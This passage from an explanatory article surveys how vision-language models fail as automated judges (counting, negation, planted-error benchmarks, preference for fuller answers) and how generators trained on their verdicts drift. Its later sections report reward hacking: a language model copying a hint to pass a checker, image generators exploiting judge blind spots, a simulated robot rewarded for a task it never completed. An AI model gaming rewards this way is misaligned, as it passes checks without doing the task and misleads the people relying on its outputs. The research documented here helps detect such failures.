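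| Model | One type | Two types | Three types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 60 | 56 | 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58 | 54 | 30 |
| GLM 4.5V | 56 | 49 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 39 | 23 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26 | 21 | 22 |

Guo and colleagues describe counting with one type as reliable, but even the best model was wrong 40% of the time. A judge would also have to get every number in the request right. If Qwen's errors on the three types were independent, it would count all three correctly in about 9% of images (0.45³).

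Nobody expects a particular number of circles on a white page, so knowledge of familiar objects cannot explain these errors. Qwen's counts for a single type were off by 4% on average, which means the wrong ones missed by roughly 10%. The models estimated the quantity fairly well but got the exact number wrong, whereas on VLMBias's altered animals most of their answers were one predictable value.

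It is less clear that mixing types itself makes counting harder, because an image with three types also has about three times as many shapes as an image with one, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Guo and colleagues also report that accuracy fell when they told models to count one type after another. However, the baseline in that comparison repeats the scores for images with a single type, so the fall may only reflect harder images.

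Training may also give models a preference for certain numbers regardless of the object. *CountVideoBench* (2026) summarises earlier findings that CLIP's predicted counts cluster on a few frequent values, and that learning from images and captions gives a model almost no training in counting. Many VLMs use encoders trained this way.

The two benchmarks therefore point to separate weaknesses. Models miscount when there are many objects, and they default to the usual number when the object is familiar. o4-mini's response to the hint suggests that fixing the second weakness does not always fix the first.

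### Counting by newer models

Scores on VLMBias itself have risen. GPT-5, released in August 2025, reached 30.72%, with 84.72% on chess pieces but only 4.76% on animals. *SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports 60.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but this figure is not directly comparable because it combines the counting questions with the easier yes-or-no ones.

Models still miscount in new images. In the counting part of *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), another benchmark of altered images, GPT-5 scored 93.2% on the originals and 15.1% on the altered versions, and 84.5% of its answers to the altered versions followed prior knowledge. Lan and colleagues made 100 new images of things such as a five-legged chair, on which six models from 2026 scored between 14% and 26%. These scores exaggerate how common the failure is, because the researchers kept only images that Gemini 3.5 Flash had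 got wrong in an initial test. They also asked for just a number, without reasoning. But they didn't use the other five models to select images, and those models scored no more than 20%, so the failures are not peculiar to Gemini.

The most recent models have trouble with mirrors and glass. *PhysCount* (Lu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 models on 546 photographs in which one object can appear several times. If a photograph shows four cats and one of them is also reflected in a mirror, the right answer is five for views and four for cats. Each photograph comes with about seven such questions for each kind of object.

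Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model, answered all the questions in a group correctly 13.36% of the time, compared with 3.38% for GPT-6 Astra and an average of 95.98% for people. Reflections are only part of the difficulty. When asked only how many views of the object were visible, Gemini was off by 20% on average and GPT-6 Astra by 25%, compared with 0.6% for people.

Lu and colleagues normally asked each question separately. When they gave Qwen3.8-27B all the questions about an object together, the share of groups it got entirely right rose from 7.37% to 23.96%. Asking a judge questions separately may therefore remove useful context when the answers depend on one another.

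Counting large numbers of objects is also still difficult. *OpenVLHarness* (2026), a system that gives VLMs visual tools, improved counting most for images with 11 to 50 objects, but exact counting above 100 remained essentially unsolved. The same paper found that several popular counting benchmarks consist almost entirely of images with ten objects or fewer, so a high score on them is weak evidence of accuracy on crowded scenes.

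### Why "no dog" scores much like "dog"

For embedding scorers, the main test of negation is NegBench, which Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*. It has about 79,000 examples and two tasks. In the retrieval task, the model searches a collection for images that fit a description such as "a beach with no people". In the multiple-choice task, it picks the right description of an image from four. For a photograph of a dog with no cat in it, the options might be:

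- This image does not include a cat. (correct)
- This image does not include a dog.
- This image includes a cat.
- This image includes a cat but not a dog.

The standard version of CLIP scored 39% on one set of photographs, where guessing gives 25%. This was the best result among five CLIP models, and most of the others were close to chance. Larger models did no better. On another set, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct option described what was present, but only 3% when it described what was absent.

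A score of 3% is far below chance, and the example shows how it can arise. A scorer that ignores "not" compares the photograph with "cat", "dog", "cat" and "cat and dog". It chooses the second option, which fits best but is false. Alhamoud and colleagues call this tendency affirmation bias. They also found that CLIP gives nearly the same vectors to captions that mention an object and captions that negate it.

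The likely cause is that captions describe what a photograph shows and seldom mention what is missing, so the word "dog" almost always comes with a picture of a dog. CLIP learns to move a caption's vector towards those of dog images whenever the word appears, and its training data has too few captions with "no dog" for it to learn the exception. The contrastive training described in the previous section adds to the problem. Most images in a batch contain no dog, so "no dog" would hardly help the model find the matching image even if more captions included it.

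Training on negated captions helps, but only partly. Alhamoud and colleagues generated about 70 million of them, some in sets of one correct and three wrong descriptions. Training on these captions raised CLIP's multiple-choice score from 39.2% to 54.4%. The score of NegCLIP, a version of CLIP retrained on swapped captions, rose from 28.6% to 56.2%. CLIP reached only 47.3% when trained on ordinary negated captions alone, so training it to tell right from wrong negations also mattered. This fits the argument of *Bi-MCQ* (2026) that the problem comes partly from how these models compare images with text, not only from a shortage of examples.

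Training can also teach a model to detect negation without identifying what is absent. ConCLIP, an earlier model built to handle negation, learned to separate negated captions from positive ones but gave nearly the same vector to all the negated ones, whatever the object.

### Negated questions for generative models

Generative VLMs handle negation better. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su et al., 2025) tested 20 of them on 7,379 two-choice questions. GPT-4o negated questions from existing benchmarks, so that "Who wrote this book?" became "Who did not write this book?" and the right and wrong answers swapped. The best model, Qwen2-VL-72B, fell from 92.2% on the original questions to 72.7% on the negated ones. The average fall was 29.7 points. People scored 89% on a sample of 100 questions, and most of their errors came from a lack of specialist knowledge.

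A simple model helps to interpret these scores. Let *a* be the accuracy on the original questions and *f* the share of negated questions in which the model takes account of "not". When it ignores the word, it gives the answer to the original question, which is now wrong whenever it used to be right. The expected accuracy is then

*f* · *a* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *a*).

For Qwen2-VL-72B, *a* is 0.922 and the score is 0.727, so *f* is about 0.77. By this estimate, the model overlooked "not" in almost a quarter of the questions.

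The formula also accounts for a pattern Zhang and colleagues noticed in some model families, in which accuracy on negated questions first fell and then rose as models got larger. If a model always ignores "not", raising its accuracy on the original questions from 60% to 90% lowers its accuracy on the negated ones from 40% to 10%. Its accuracy on negated questions recovers only when it also learns to take "not" into account. Models may again get little practice, since "not" appears in just 1.1% of the conversations used to fine-tune LLaVA, a typical VLM.

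The 20 models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how often a current judge would overlook a "not". A developer can also avoid the negated question by asking whether the image contains a dog and having a program reverse the answer. This removes the difficulty with language, but the judge still has to notice what is in the image. Lan and colleagues tested whether six models could do this in scenes where an unexpected object replaced a typical one, such as a toaster in place of a laboratory microscope. The models had to say whether each object was visible, before and after the change. None got all four answers right in more than 10% of the cases, but the researchers had again selected the cases for difficulty.

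### Five fingers and six

Suppose a developer tests an image generator with two prompts, "a hand with exactly five fingers" and "a hand with exactly six fingers". The generator ignores the number, so for each prompt, 80 of its 100 images show five fingers and 20 show six. The judge counts every five-fingered hand correctly but reports five for 95% of the six-fingered ones, which is close to the rate at which the models in VLMBias gave the usual number of legs.

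| | Five fingers requested | Six fingers requested |
|---|---|---|
| Correct images | 80 | 20 |
| Correct images accepted | 80 | 1 |
| Wrong images accepted | 19 | 0 |
| Success rate according to the judge | 99% | 1% |
| True success rate | 80% | 20% |

The same weakness leads the judge to accept wrong images for the first prompt and reject correct ones for the second. In both cases, correct images earn an average reward only 0.05 higher than wrong ones, which provides very little training signal. The problem is harder to notice with the first prompt, because a score of 99% gives the developer no reason to look at the images.

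By contrast, a judge that recognises a hand but ignores the number accepts all 100 images for both prompts, including the 80 ordinary hands that the second prompt did not ask for. The generator can then earn full reward by drawing ordinary hands, and may never learn to draw the unusual ones.

Negation can make the reward favor outputs that contradict the prompt. If an embedding scorer treats "a park with no dogs" much like "a park with dogs", it scores a park with a dog higher than one without dogs, and training on that score would teach the generator to add a dog.

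## Planted errors shown to frontier vision-language judges

In most of the tests described so far, a model answers a direct question, such as how many legs an animal has, or matches images with captions. A judge receives a request and an output, and usually has to find any error without being told where to look. A planted-error test measures this ability by putting a known error into a good output and checking whether the judge's verdict changes.

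In April 2026, Khan and colleagues published FOCUS, a large test of this kind. They used it to test four judges that were among the strongest models at the time: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B.

### How FOCUS plants errors

In one half of FOCUS, the judge grades a written answer to a question about an image. In the other half, it grades an image generated from a prompt. The 600 questions and 750 prompts came from existing benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, Gemini 3 Pro Image generated the images, and people reviewed both. Gemini 3.1 Pro then introduced an error of a specified kind, either by rewriting the answer or by writing an instruction for Gemini 3 Pro Image to edit the image. For example, one answer described a cardboard tiger standing in front of some cereal boxes in a shop and hiding them. The flawed version described the boxes as partly hiding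 the tiger.

Annotators compared each altered output with the original. They rejected errors that were nonsensical or too obvious, and labelled some changes as harmless, such as paraphrases and image edits that do not contradict the prompt. The final set has 3,097 outputs with real errors and 992 with harmless changes.

Only 350 of the 1,844 flawed images have structural errors, meaning wrong or swapped attributes, wrong positions, extra or missing objects, or something the prompt ruled out, such as a car in a scene with "no cars". The rest have problems such as misspelt signs, clashing styles or shadows that point towards the light. The overall results therefore show how well the judges notice errors of all kinds.

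The definition of a miss depends on how the researchers asked for the verdict:

- In single-answer scoring, the judge misses an error if the flawed output gets the same score as the original.
- In pairwise comparison, it misses an error if it does not choose the original alone, so a tie is a miss.
- In reference-guided scoring, the judge sees the original as a reference and misses an error if it gives the flawed output full marks.

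These definitions differ in strictness. In single-answer scoring, even a higher score for the flawed output counts as a detection. With a reference, any deduction counts, whatever the reason. In a pairwise comparison, a judge that picked at random would miss about half the errors.

### How many errors the judges missed

The table shows the percentage of errors in generated images that each judge missed.

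| Way of asking | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, plain | 46.2 | 53.6 | 53.1 | 54.8 |
| Single score, rubric | 46.2 | 52.3 | 56.3 | 54.2 |
| Single score, named axes | 33.0 | 34.0 | 42.2 | 46.5 |
| Pairwise, plain | 31.5 | 31.8 | 36.1 | 32.8 |
| Pairwise, named axes | 17.7 | 24.4 | 23.6 | 25.9 |
| With a reference | 21.7 | 30.0 | 27.9 | 27.8 |

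With plain single scoring, about half of the errors did not change the score. The judges did better on written answers, missing 32% to 44% of the errors with plain single scoring and 12% to 16% in pairwise comparisons with named axes.

An axis is an aspect of quality that the judge assesses separately, such as faithfulness to the prompt, completeness or image quality. Naming the axes cut misses in single scoring of images by 8 to 20 percentage points. A likely reason is that a wrong colour may not lower the overall grade of an attractive picture, but is harder to overlook when faithfulness has its own grade. A generic rubric, which describes what each grade means, made little difference for images and slightly increased misses on written answers for all four judges.

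More reasoning did not reliably help either. The results above come from each model's highest reasoning setting, but Khan and colleagues also tried lower ones. More reasoning improved single scoring of written answers, but the medium setting worked best for images. In pairwise comparisons, the low or medium setting generally beat the high one. The researchers could not see the models' reasoning, so the cause is unknown.

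In single scoring, the hardest errors to detect in written answers included wrong objects, attributes and positions, and the hardest in images were violations of physics and common sense. The annotators saw both versions of each image side by side, with a description of the edit. Their approval shows the error is real, but a person who graded only the flawed image might have missed it too.

### Harmless edits often change the score too

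Detecting errors is less useful if the judge also changes its score when nothing is wrong. The next table shows what percentage of the judges' image scores changed after a real error and after a harmless edit.

| Judge | Plain: real error | Plain: harmless edit | Axes: real error | Axes: harmless edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.8 | 45.3 | 67.0 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.4 | 37.3 | 66.0 | 57.0 |
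| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.9 | 36.0 | 57.8 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 45.2 | 31.7 | 53.5 | 39.8 |

Real errors changed the score more often than harmless edits did, but only by 8 to 14 percentage points. Naming the axes raised both rates by similar amounts. On written answers, GPT-5.4 with named axes changed its scores for 71.8% of the real errors and 71.6% of the harmless edits.

These percentages count score changes in either direction, so they probably understate how well the judges distinguish real errors from harmless edits. A real error should mostly lower the score, while a harmless edit could raise or lower it. Even so, naming axes seems to help largely by making judges more sensitive to any change. Khan and colleagues also suggest that axes make judges overreact to minor differences.

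### Is pairwise comparison the answer?

Khan and colleagues recommend pairwise comparison with named axes. For every judge, its miss rate on images was the lowest or within a point of the lowest. Earlier studies found that text judges did best with a reference instead. However, the judges rarely called a tie when two images were equally good. With named axes, Gemini picked a winner in at least 86% of the harmless pairs, and the other judges in at least 81%.

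It is not clear which image Gemini preferred in these pairs. If Khan and colleagues also applied their definition of a miss to the harmless pairs, Gemini chose the original over a harmlessly edited copy 86% of the time and over a flawed copy 82% of the time. In that case, it may have been reacting partly to traces of editing or a loss of quality. The paper's discussion suggests another reading, that 86% is the share of harmless pairs Gemini did not call equal.

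The comparisons in FOCUS are also easier than most real ones. The two images differ mainly in one planned edit, and when the edit is an error, the original is always better. Two images that a generator draws from scratch can differ in layout, lighting and style, and both can be wrong. Suppose each image has an independent 80% chance of having its colours swapped. Both images will then be wrong in 64% of pairs, and only 32% of pairs will contain one correct and one wrong image. A developer who needs correct images has to add a check that can reject both.

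*One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) found that a judge's preference between two images could change when a third was added, even though the judge rated the third below both.

When a VLM selects images, it seems to favour wrong ones whose errors other VLMs also overlook, so checking them with a different VLM does not remove the shared weaknesses. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a VLM picked the best of 16 images for each prompt. Three other VLM judges then passed a far larger share of the wrong images among these picks than among the outputs of a generator trained by reinforcement learning. One was four times as large as the main judge, and another came from a different model family.

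Reference-guided scoring is an alternative when a good reference exists. Khan and colleagues replaced the original reference image with a different correct image for the same prompt. Gemini's miss rate fell from 21.7% to 16.5% and Qwen's from 27.8% to 17.3%, which the researchers attribute to the visual variety of the new references. But a judge that marked images down just for looking different from the reference would also do better on this measure. For written answers, new references slightly increased the miss rate.

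### Gemini as both author and judge

Gemini models produced both the originals and the errors in FOCUS, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the best judge of images. A simple preference for images from Gemini models would not explain that result, because Gemini 3 Pro Image made both versions of each image.

Gemini 3.1 Pro may have a subtler advantage on written answers. It wrote the correct ones, so any answer it works out while judging is likely to resemble them. But it did not consistently lead on written answers. In single scoring with named axes, Gemini missed 27.8% of the errors in them and Claude missed 24.6%.

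FOCUS is also limited to errors that Gemini could come up with and, for images, draw convincingly, so it may not cover mistakes that other generators make. Annotators removed obvious errors, which makes the test harder than a random sample of generated images. A version with errors from several models would show whether the ranking of the judges depends on Gemini's role.

### Preferring the fuller answer

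In a pairwise comparison of written answers, a judge may prefer the more detailed one even if the detail is wrong. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, call this informativeness bias. In one example, the question asks for the name of a park. The correct answer says the image does not show the name. The other answer gives a name and claims it is written on a bench. The judge chose the second answer, although when the researchers asked the same model directly, it correctly replied that the name was not visible.

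They first tested how much judges use the image. On a benchmark of human preferences between answers, GPT-4o agreed with people 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. Across six models and two benchmarks, the image never added more than about four points. This does not prove the models ignore the image, since the text alone may often be enough to recognise the better answer.

To separate the two cases, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o label the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image. They measured the bias as the judge's accuracy when people preferred the more informative answer minus its accuracy when people preferred the other one. GPT-4o was right 85.3% of the time in the first case and 26.3% in the second, a bias of 59 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of 40.6 points.

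Plain accuracy hides the problem because people preferred the fuller answer in 68% of the pairs. When the researchers balanced the two cases, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%, close to chance. Length explains only part of the bias, since the gap among answers of nearly equal length was still 44.6 points for GPT-4o and 33.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The measure assumes that people chose the less informative answer because it was more accurate. They may sometimes have preferred it for another reason, such as clarity, so not every disagreement means that the judge accepted a false claim.

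Zou and colleagues propose a remedy called BIRCH, which has three steps:

1. The judge checks both answers against the image and corrects them. If an answer mentions a "Boeing 747" but the model of the aircraft is not identifiable, the corrected version calls it a commercial airliner and explains the change.
2. The judge merges the corrected answers into one reference.
3. It compares the original answers with this reference and picks the better one.

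The reference covers the details in both answers, so the judge has less reason to reject a correct detail just because the reference leaves it out. That was a problem with a simpler method, in which the judge first wrote its own answer and used it as the reference. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy with each method, in percent.

| Method | All pairs | Fuller answer preferred by people | Other answer preferred by people |
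|---|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison | 66.5 | 85.3 | 26.3 |
| Own answer as reference | 65.1 | 80.7 | 31.8 |
| BIRCH | 75.8 | 90.1 | 45.3 |

BIRCH improved all eight models tested, by up to 9.8 points. It takes about twice as long as a plain comparison, and it helped weaker models less, presumably because they are worse at correcting the answers. Even with BIRCH, GPT-4o was wrong more than half the time when people preferred the less informative answer. The same model writes the reference and makes the final choice, so a false detail can survive the correction, or the judge can still choose the fuller answer.

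The eight judges are older than those in FOCUS, and newer models may be less biased. *MM-JudgeBias*, by Lee, Park and Im, similarly found that many VLM judges give unreliable verdicts when evidence is missing or mismatched. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that training a judge on perceptual errors makes it less susceptible to fluent but visually wrong answers.

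### Accuracy by type of error

*FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) uses errors that image generators made on their own, unlike the planted errors in FOCUS. It has 25 to 30 prompts for each of 27 types of failure, such as wrong counts, colours on the wrong objects and ignored negations. Five generators produced more than 3,750 images from these prompts, and people marked each image as a success or a failure.

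The FineGRAIN judge combines a language model and a VLM. The language model turns the prompt into questions about the likely failure, such as "How many dogs are in this image?", the VLM answers them, and the language model compares the answers with the prompt. The VLM does not normally see the prompt, because Hayes and colleagues found that showing it made the VLM more likely to judge the image correct, which reduced accuracy for some types of failure.

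On prompts that some but not all generators got right, FineGRAIN agreed with people 67.4% of the time. VQAScore, which uses the probability a VLM assigns to the image matching the prompt, agreed 57.7% of the time when the researchers counted scores above 0.9 as a pass. One prompt asked for a person hitting a drum with sand on it, which should make the sand fly up. FineGRAIN accepted only the correct image, while VQAScore gave two of the wrong images higher scores than the correct one.

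Agreement with people varied widely by type of failure. FineGRAIN came close to human performance on counts and long passages of text, but disagreed with people on more than half of the surreal scenes. VQAScore agreed with people 84% of the time on colour binding, its best category, but less than 30% of the time on images containing text.

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many images were correct, because high agreement on one type of failure may only mean that the judge usually gives the verdict most common for that type. Human graders found no correct images from any of the five generators for the main counting and long-text prompts, so a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with them on all of those images. For colour binding, people accepted 84% of the images in the full set, so a judge that accepted everything would have matched VQAScore's figure for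 that category.

The same applies to the averages across all 27 types. In a separate comparison, three VLMs used with tailored questions (Molmo-72B, InternVL3-78B and Pixtral-124B) had accuracies between 74% and 77%. Rejecting every image would give an accuracy of about 67%, because people rejected about two thirds of the full set.

### Newer judges and tests with matched failures

Developers have since released successors to all four FOCUS judges. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, tested one newer model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and eight older ones. They took correct step-by-step answers to questions about images, changed one visual claim in each, and checked whether each judge scored the correct version higher. A judge that ignored the image would succeed at most half the time.

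Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded 87% of the time on average, compared with 65% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash and 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. VisualPRM-8B, a much smaller model trained to check reasoning steps, reached 85%. The averages give equal weight to four datasets, two of which have only 16 and 22 examples, so small differences mean little.

Khanbayov and Kurban also ran the test in reverse. They kept the false claim and edited the image to make it true, which should change the verdict. On one dataset, Llama-3.2-Vision detected every false claim in the text but scored zero on this second test. It had clearly used the original images, so a low score on edited images does not prove that a judge ignores the image. The model may be unable to make out the edit. This could also partly explain why the FOCUS judges missed more errors in images than in written answers.

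Newer models can also fail by rejecting too much. In *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether an agent in a simple grid world had completed a task, such as opening doors in the right order. They paired each successful run with one in which the agent attempted the same actions but failed because of a small change to the world. A simulator determined the correct verdict. The judges saw each run as either one combined image or a series of separate images.

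| Judge | Successful runs accepted, combined / separate (%) | Both runs judged correctly, combined / separate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6 / 6 | 6 / 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 / 12 | 6 / 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72 / 67 | 67 / 67 |
| GPT-4o | 28 / 78 | 22 / 72 |
| Qwen3-235B | 67 / 67 | 0 / 0 |

GPT-5.4 rejected nearly every run, so it would have scored very well on a test containing only failures. Qwen3-235B accepted two thirds of the successful runs but never judged both runs in a pair correctly. GPT-4o's results depended heavily on the format, although both formats showed the same events.

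Judging from its percentages, the table appears to rest on only about 18 pairs, and a grid world is very different from a photograph. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also found that some models made a substantial part of their errors because they had difficulty reading the grid. The older GPT-4o still did far better than GPT-5.4 with separate images, so a newer model is not necessarily a better judge for a particular task.

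## Image generators trained against automated judges

Developers use judges both to select finished images and to reward a generator during training. Errors the judge cannot detect limit how well selection works, and training on the judge's verdicts can make them more common.

### From selection to training

Suppose a generator produces 100 images for a prompt. Thirty are correct, 10 contain errors that the judge cannot detect, and 60 contain errors that it detects. If the developer keeps only the 40 images the judge accepts, 75% of them are correct, up from 30% before selection. Generating 1,000 images would not raise this percentage, because the judge would accept about 300 correct images and about 100 incorrect ones.

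The same limit applies when the developer needs only one image. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of ending up with a correct output after *N* attempts, if the developer picks at random among the accepted ones. Let *a* be the share of outputs that are correct and accepted, and *s* the share that the judge accepts overall. The chance is

(*a*/*s*) · (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

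With *a* = 0.30 and *s* = 0.40, the chance is 30% for one image, 65% for four and 74% for eight, and it never exceeds 75%. If the highest-scoring image is picked instead, the limit becomes the share of top-scoring images that are correct, which can be higher or lower. Adding judges may not help much if they miss the same errors. In one set of mathematics answers that Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong ones were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges.

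The limit is lower for hard prompts, because a judge's approvals are less reliable when few of the outputs are correct. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that false acceptances became more frequent as the number of attempts grew, because the easy tasks passed within a few attempts, leaving only the hard ones. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematical reasoning, where accepted answers were more likely to be wrong if they had taken more attempts.

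Selection doesn't change the generator, but training changes how often it produces each kind of image. If training made all accepted images more likely in the same proportion, 75% of the generator's images would end up correct. But correct images and wrongly accepted ones receive the same reward, so the reward doesn't keep the ratio between them fixed. The generator's output can shift towards whichever kind is easier to produce.

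Moya and colleagues produced an extreme shift of this kind in a small language model. The model had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending, so copying the hint earned full reward. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on answers of which 30% were correct, 30% were wrong but would pass, and 40% would fail. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When they audited a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, the share of correct answers was 95.2%.

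Their analysis identifies two causes of such a shift. First, false acceptances contribute to the training signal in proportion to their share of the accepted outputs, so a large share tends to reinforce itself. Second, changes that favor correct outputs over rejected ones can favor false acceptances even more, or less. In a simpler simulation, the result depended on what share of the accepted outputs were wrong at the start. Correctness kept improving when that share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell throughout when it was 50%.

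### Four rewards for the same generator

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, studied what an image generator learns from different judges. They trained Janus-Pro-1B, a small generator from the Chinese company DeepSeek, separately on four rewards:

- HPS, a preference score learned from people's choices between images
- Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for the objects named in the prompt
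- ORM, a VLM fine-tuned to decide whether an image matches its prompt
- HPS and Grounding DINO combined

Training ran for about 3,000 steps, and the researchers tracked eight scores throughout, including those not used in the reward. The table shows the main changes for the three single rewards. DeQA measures image quality.

| Reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, aesthetic score | Grounding DINO, ORM |
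| Grounding DINO | Grounding DINO | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA |
| ORM | ORM | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA |

The combined reward gave steadier but moderate gains. Three other scores, PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, did not rise consistently under any reward.

The images reflected what each judge measures. Training against HPS produced bright backgrounds and oversaturated colours, while training against Grounding DINO or ORM produced simpler scenes centred on the requested objects. Adding Grounding DINO to HPS did not remove the oversaturation.

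Hong and colleagues interpret the fall in the Grounding DINO score under HPS as a loss of compositional correctness. But the detector is also an automated judge, and it may have missed some objects because of the unnatural colours. In a separate benchmark, WISE, GPT-4o grades images for prompts that require general knowledge, such as "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival". Training on HPS raised the prompt-consistency score from 0.242 to 0.296 in the one-billion-parameter model but lowered it from 0.434 to 0.416 in the seven-billion-parameter version. These prompts test knowledge more than the arrangement of objects, so the results do not settle whether composition got worse.

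### Distorted and duplicated objects

Some faults appeared under all four rewards. The generators drew misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head. To test whether judges penalise such artifacts, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair were generated from the same prompt, but people had identified artifacts in only one. A judge received one point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

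| Judge | Accuracy | Clean image higher | Flawed image higher | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.53 | 108 | 94 | 0 |
| ORM | 0.56 | 39 | 14 | 149 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.58 | 46 | 13 | 143 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.65 | 86 | 24 | 92 |
| ImageReward | 0.68 | 133 | 62 | 7 |
| ArtifactReward | 0.80 | 161 | 39 | 2 |

Grounding DINO and ORM gave the clean and flawed images the same score in more than 70% of the pairs. In one example, the prompt asked for a handbag to the left of a toaster, and the detector gave both images 0.9. Training a generator on that score does not penalize the flaw. HPS never tied, but it scored the flawed image higher almost as often as the clean one, so it also gave little guidance.

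In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) use the term "equivalence class" for a set of outputs that a judge scores alike. They argue that strong optimisation moves a model towards the outputs in this set that are easiest to produce. For an image generator, for instance, drawing something that a detector recognises as a racket may be easier than drawing a well-formed racket.

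The test on pairs shows that the judges often fail to penalise artifacts, but it does not show that training made artifacts more common. GPT-4o's realism scores on WISE rose under all four rewards for the smaller model. For the larger model, they rose under two rewards but fell from 0.547 to 0.475 under HPS and to 0.517 under Grounding DINO.

### Adding a judge for what the others miss

Hong and colleagues propose the last judge in the table, ArtifactReward, as a remedy. It uses an existing VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to check whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. The score is the probability that the VLM answers "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

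The researchers left the VLM's weights unchanged and improved the question they asked it. They first tried a simple question on about 200 labelled images. A language model then examined the mistakes and proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept those that best separated clean images from flawed ones. After several rounds, the question listed specific problems, such as irregular lighting and blending errors, and included an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. If any tuning images were also in the test pairs, the accuracy of 0.80 is too high.

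Adding ArtifactReward to each of the four rewards improved the smaller model's realism on WISE by 0.085 to 0.145, on a scale from 0 to 1, but improved consistency with the prompt by no more than 0.025. The aesthetic score fell for the two rewards that included HPS, probably because the colours became less vivid. The small change in consistency is expected, because the question is about the image and doesn't mention the prompt. A well-drawn toaster to the left of a handbag would pass even if the prompt specified the reverse.

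*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to FLUX.2-dev, a much larger generator. When they trained it on a preference score alone, the score kept rising while image quality levelled off and then fell. Adding a checklist for whether the requested content was present raised the trained model's win rate against the original from 50.7% to 58.9%, with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge.

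The checklist created a new problem because it did not penalise extra objects. One prompt asked for children's toys appearing only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The generator added a solid wooden horse on the table, which made the toys easier to recognise but contradicted the prompt. Ban and colleagues then added questions about unwanted content, but only for prompts that called for strict adherence. The win rate rose to 64.2%.

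They then examined 205 of the remaining failures and found two recurring faults: unrequested garbled text, and photographic images where the prompt specified another style. They built detectors for both. Rewarding the generator for passing the detectors gave a win rate of 52.6%. Cancelling any positive preference reward when a detector found a fault, with no bonus for passing, gave 63.5%, still below the 64.2% from training without detectors. A bonus gives the generator another score to exploit, which a veto avoids. Averaging the weights of the two trained models gave the best result, 66.0%.

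People also preferred the final model. In blind comparisons on the public Arena leaderboard, its rating was 1202, compared with 1133 for the original.

### A robot rewarded for a task it never completed

A robot-learning experiment provides a clearer case of training against false acceptances, because a simulator records whether the robot actually succeeded. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot arm to fit a nut onto a peg. The only reward came from a vision-language model (VLM) that watched video of the attempt and decided whether the task was complete.

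The reward rose during training, but the robot did not complete the task in any of five runs, so every reward was a false acceptance. The VLM often classified the task as successful as soon as the arm picked up the nut. This is a relational error, since the right objects were in view but the nut was not on the peg.

Gumbsch and colleagues reduced the problem by rewording the VLM's instructions. They gave a second VLM a few demonstrations and examples of the judge's mistakes, and it proposed more precise descriptions of success. To choose among these descriptions, they weighted the rate of correctly rejected clips 100 times as heavily as the rate of correctly recognised successes. The table shows the result for a different task, in which the robot has to put a can in its place. They measured these rates on clips of the same demonstrations they used for tuning.

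| Instructions | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.1% | 0% |
| Reworded | 0% | 31.2% |

The robot learned this task better with the reworded instructions, even though the judge now missed almost a third of the successes. The method also worked on a physical robot that had to put a lid on a pot. That robot succeeded as often as one trained with a manually defined test of success.

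Researchers have known of this problem in image generation since at least 2023, when Black and colleagues reported that a generator rewarded for drawing the correct number of objects had exploited a gap in what its VLM judge checked. Language models have also exploited a logic checker that did not test whether their answers were general rules. The task asked for a general rule, but the models listed the answer for each example.

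### Do errors of relation increase?

Few studies directly measure whether relational errors in images increase during training. There is stronger evidence that common preference scores do little to discourage such errors.

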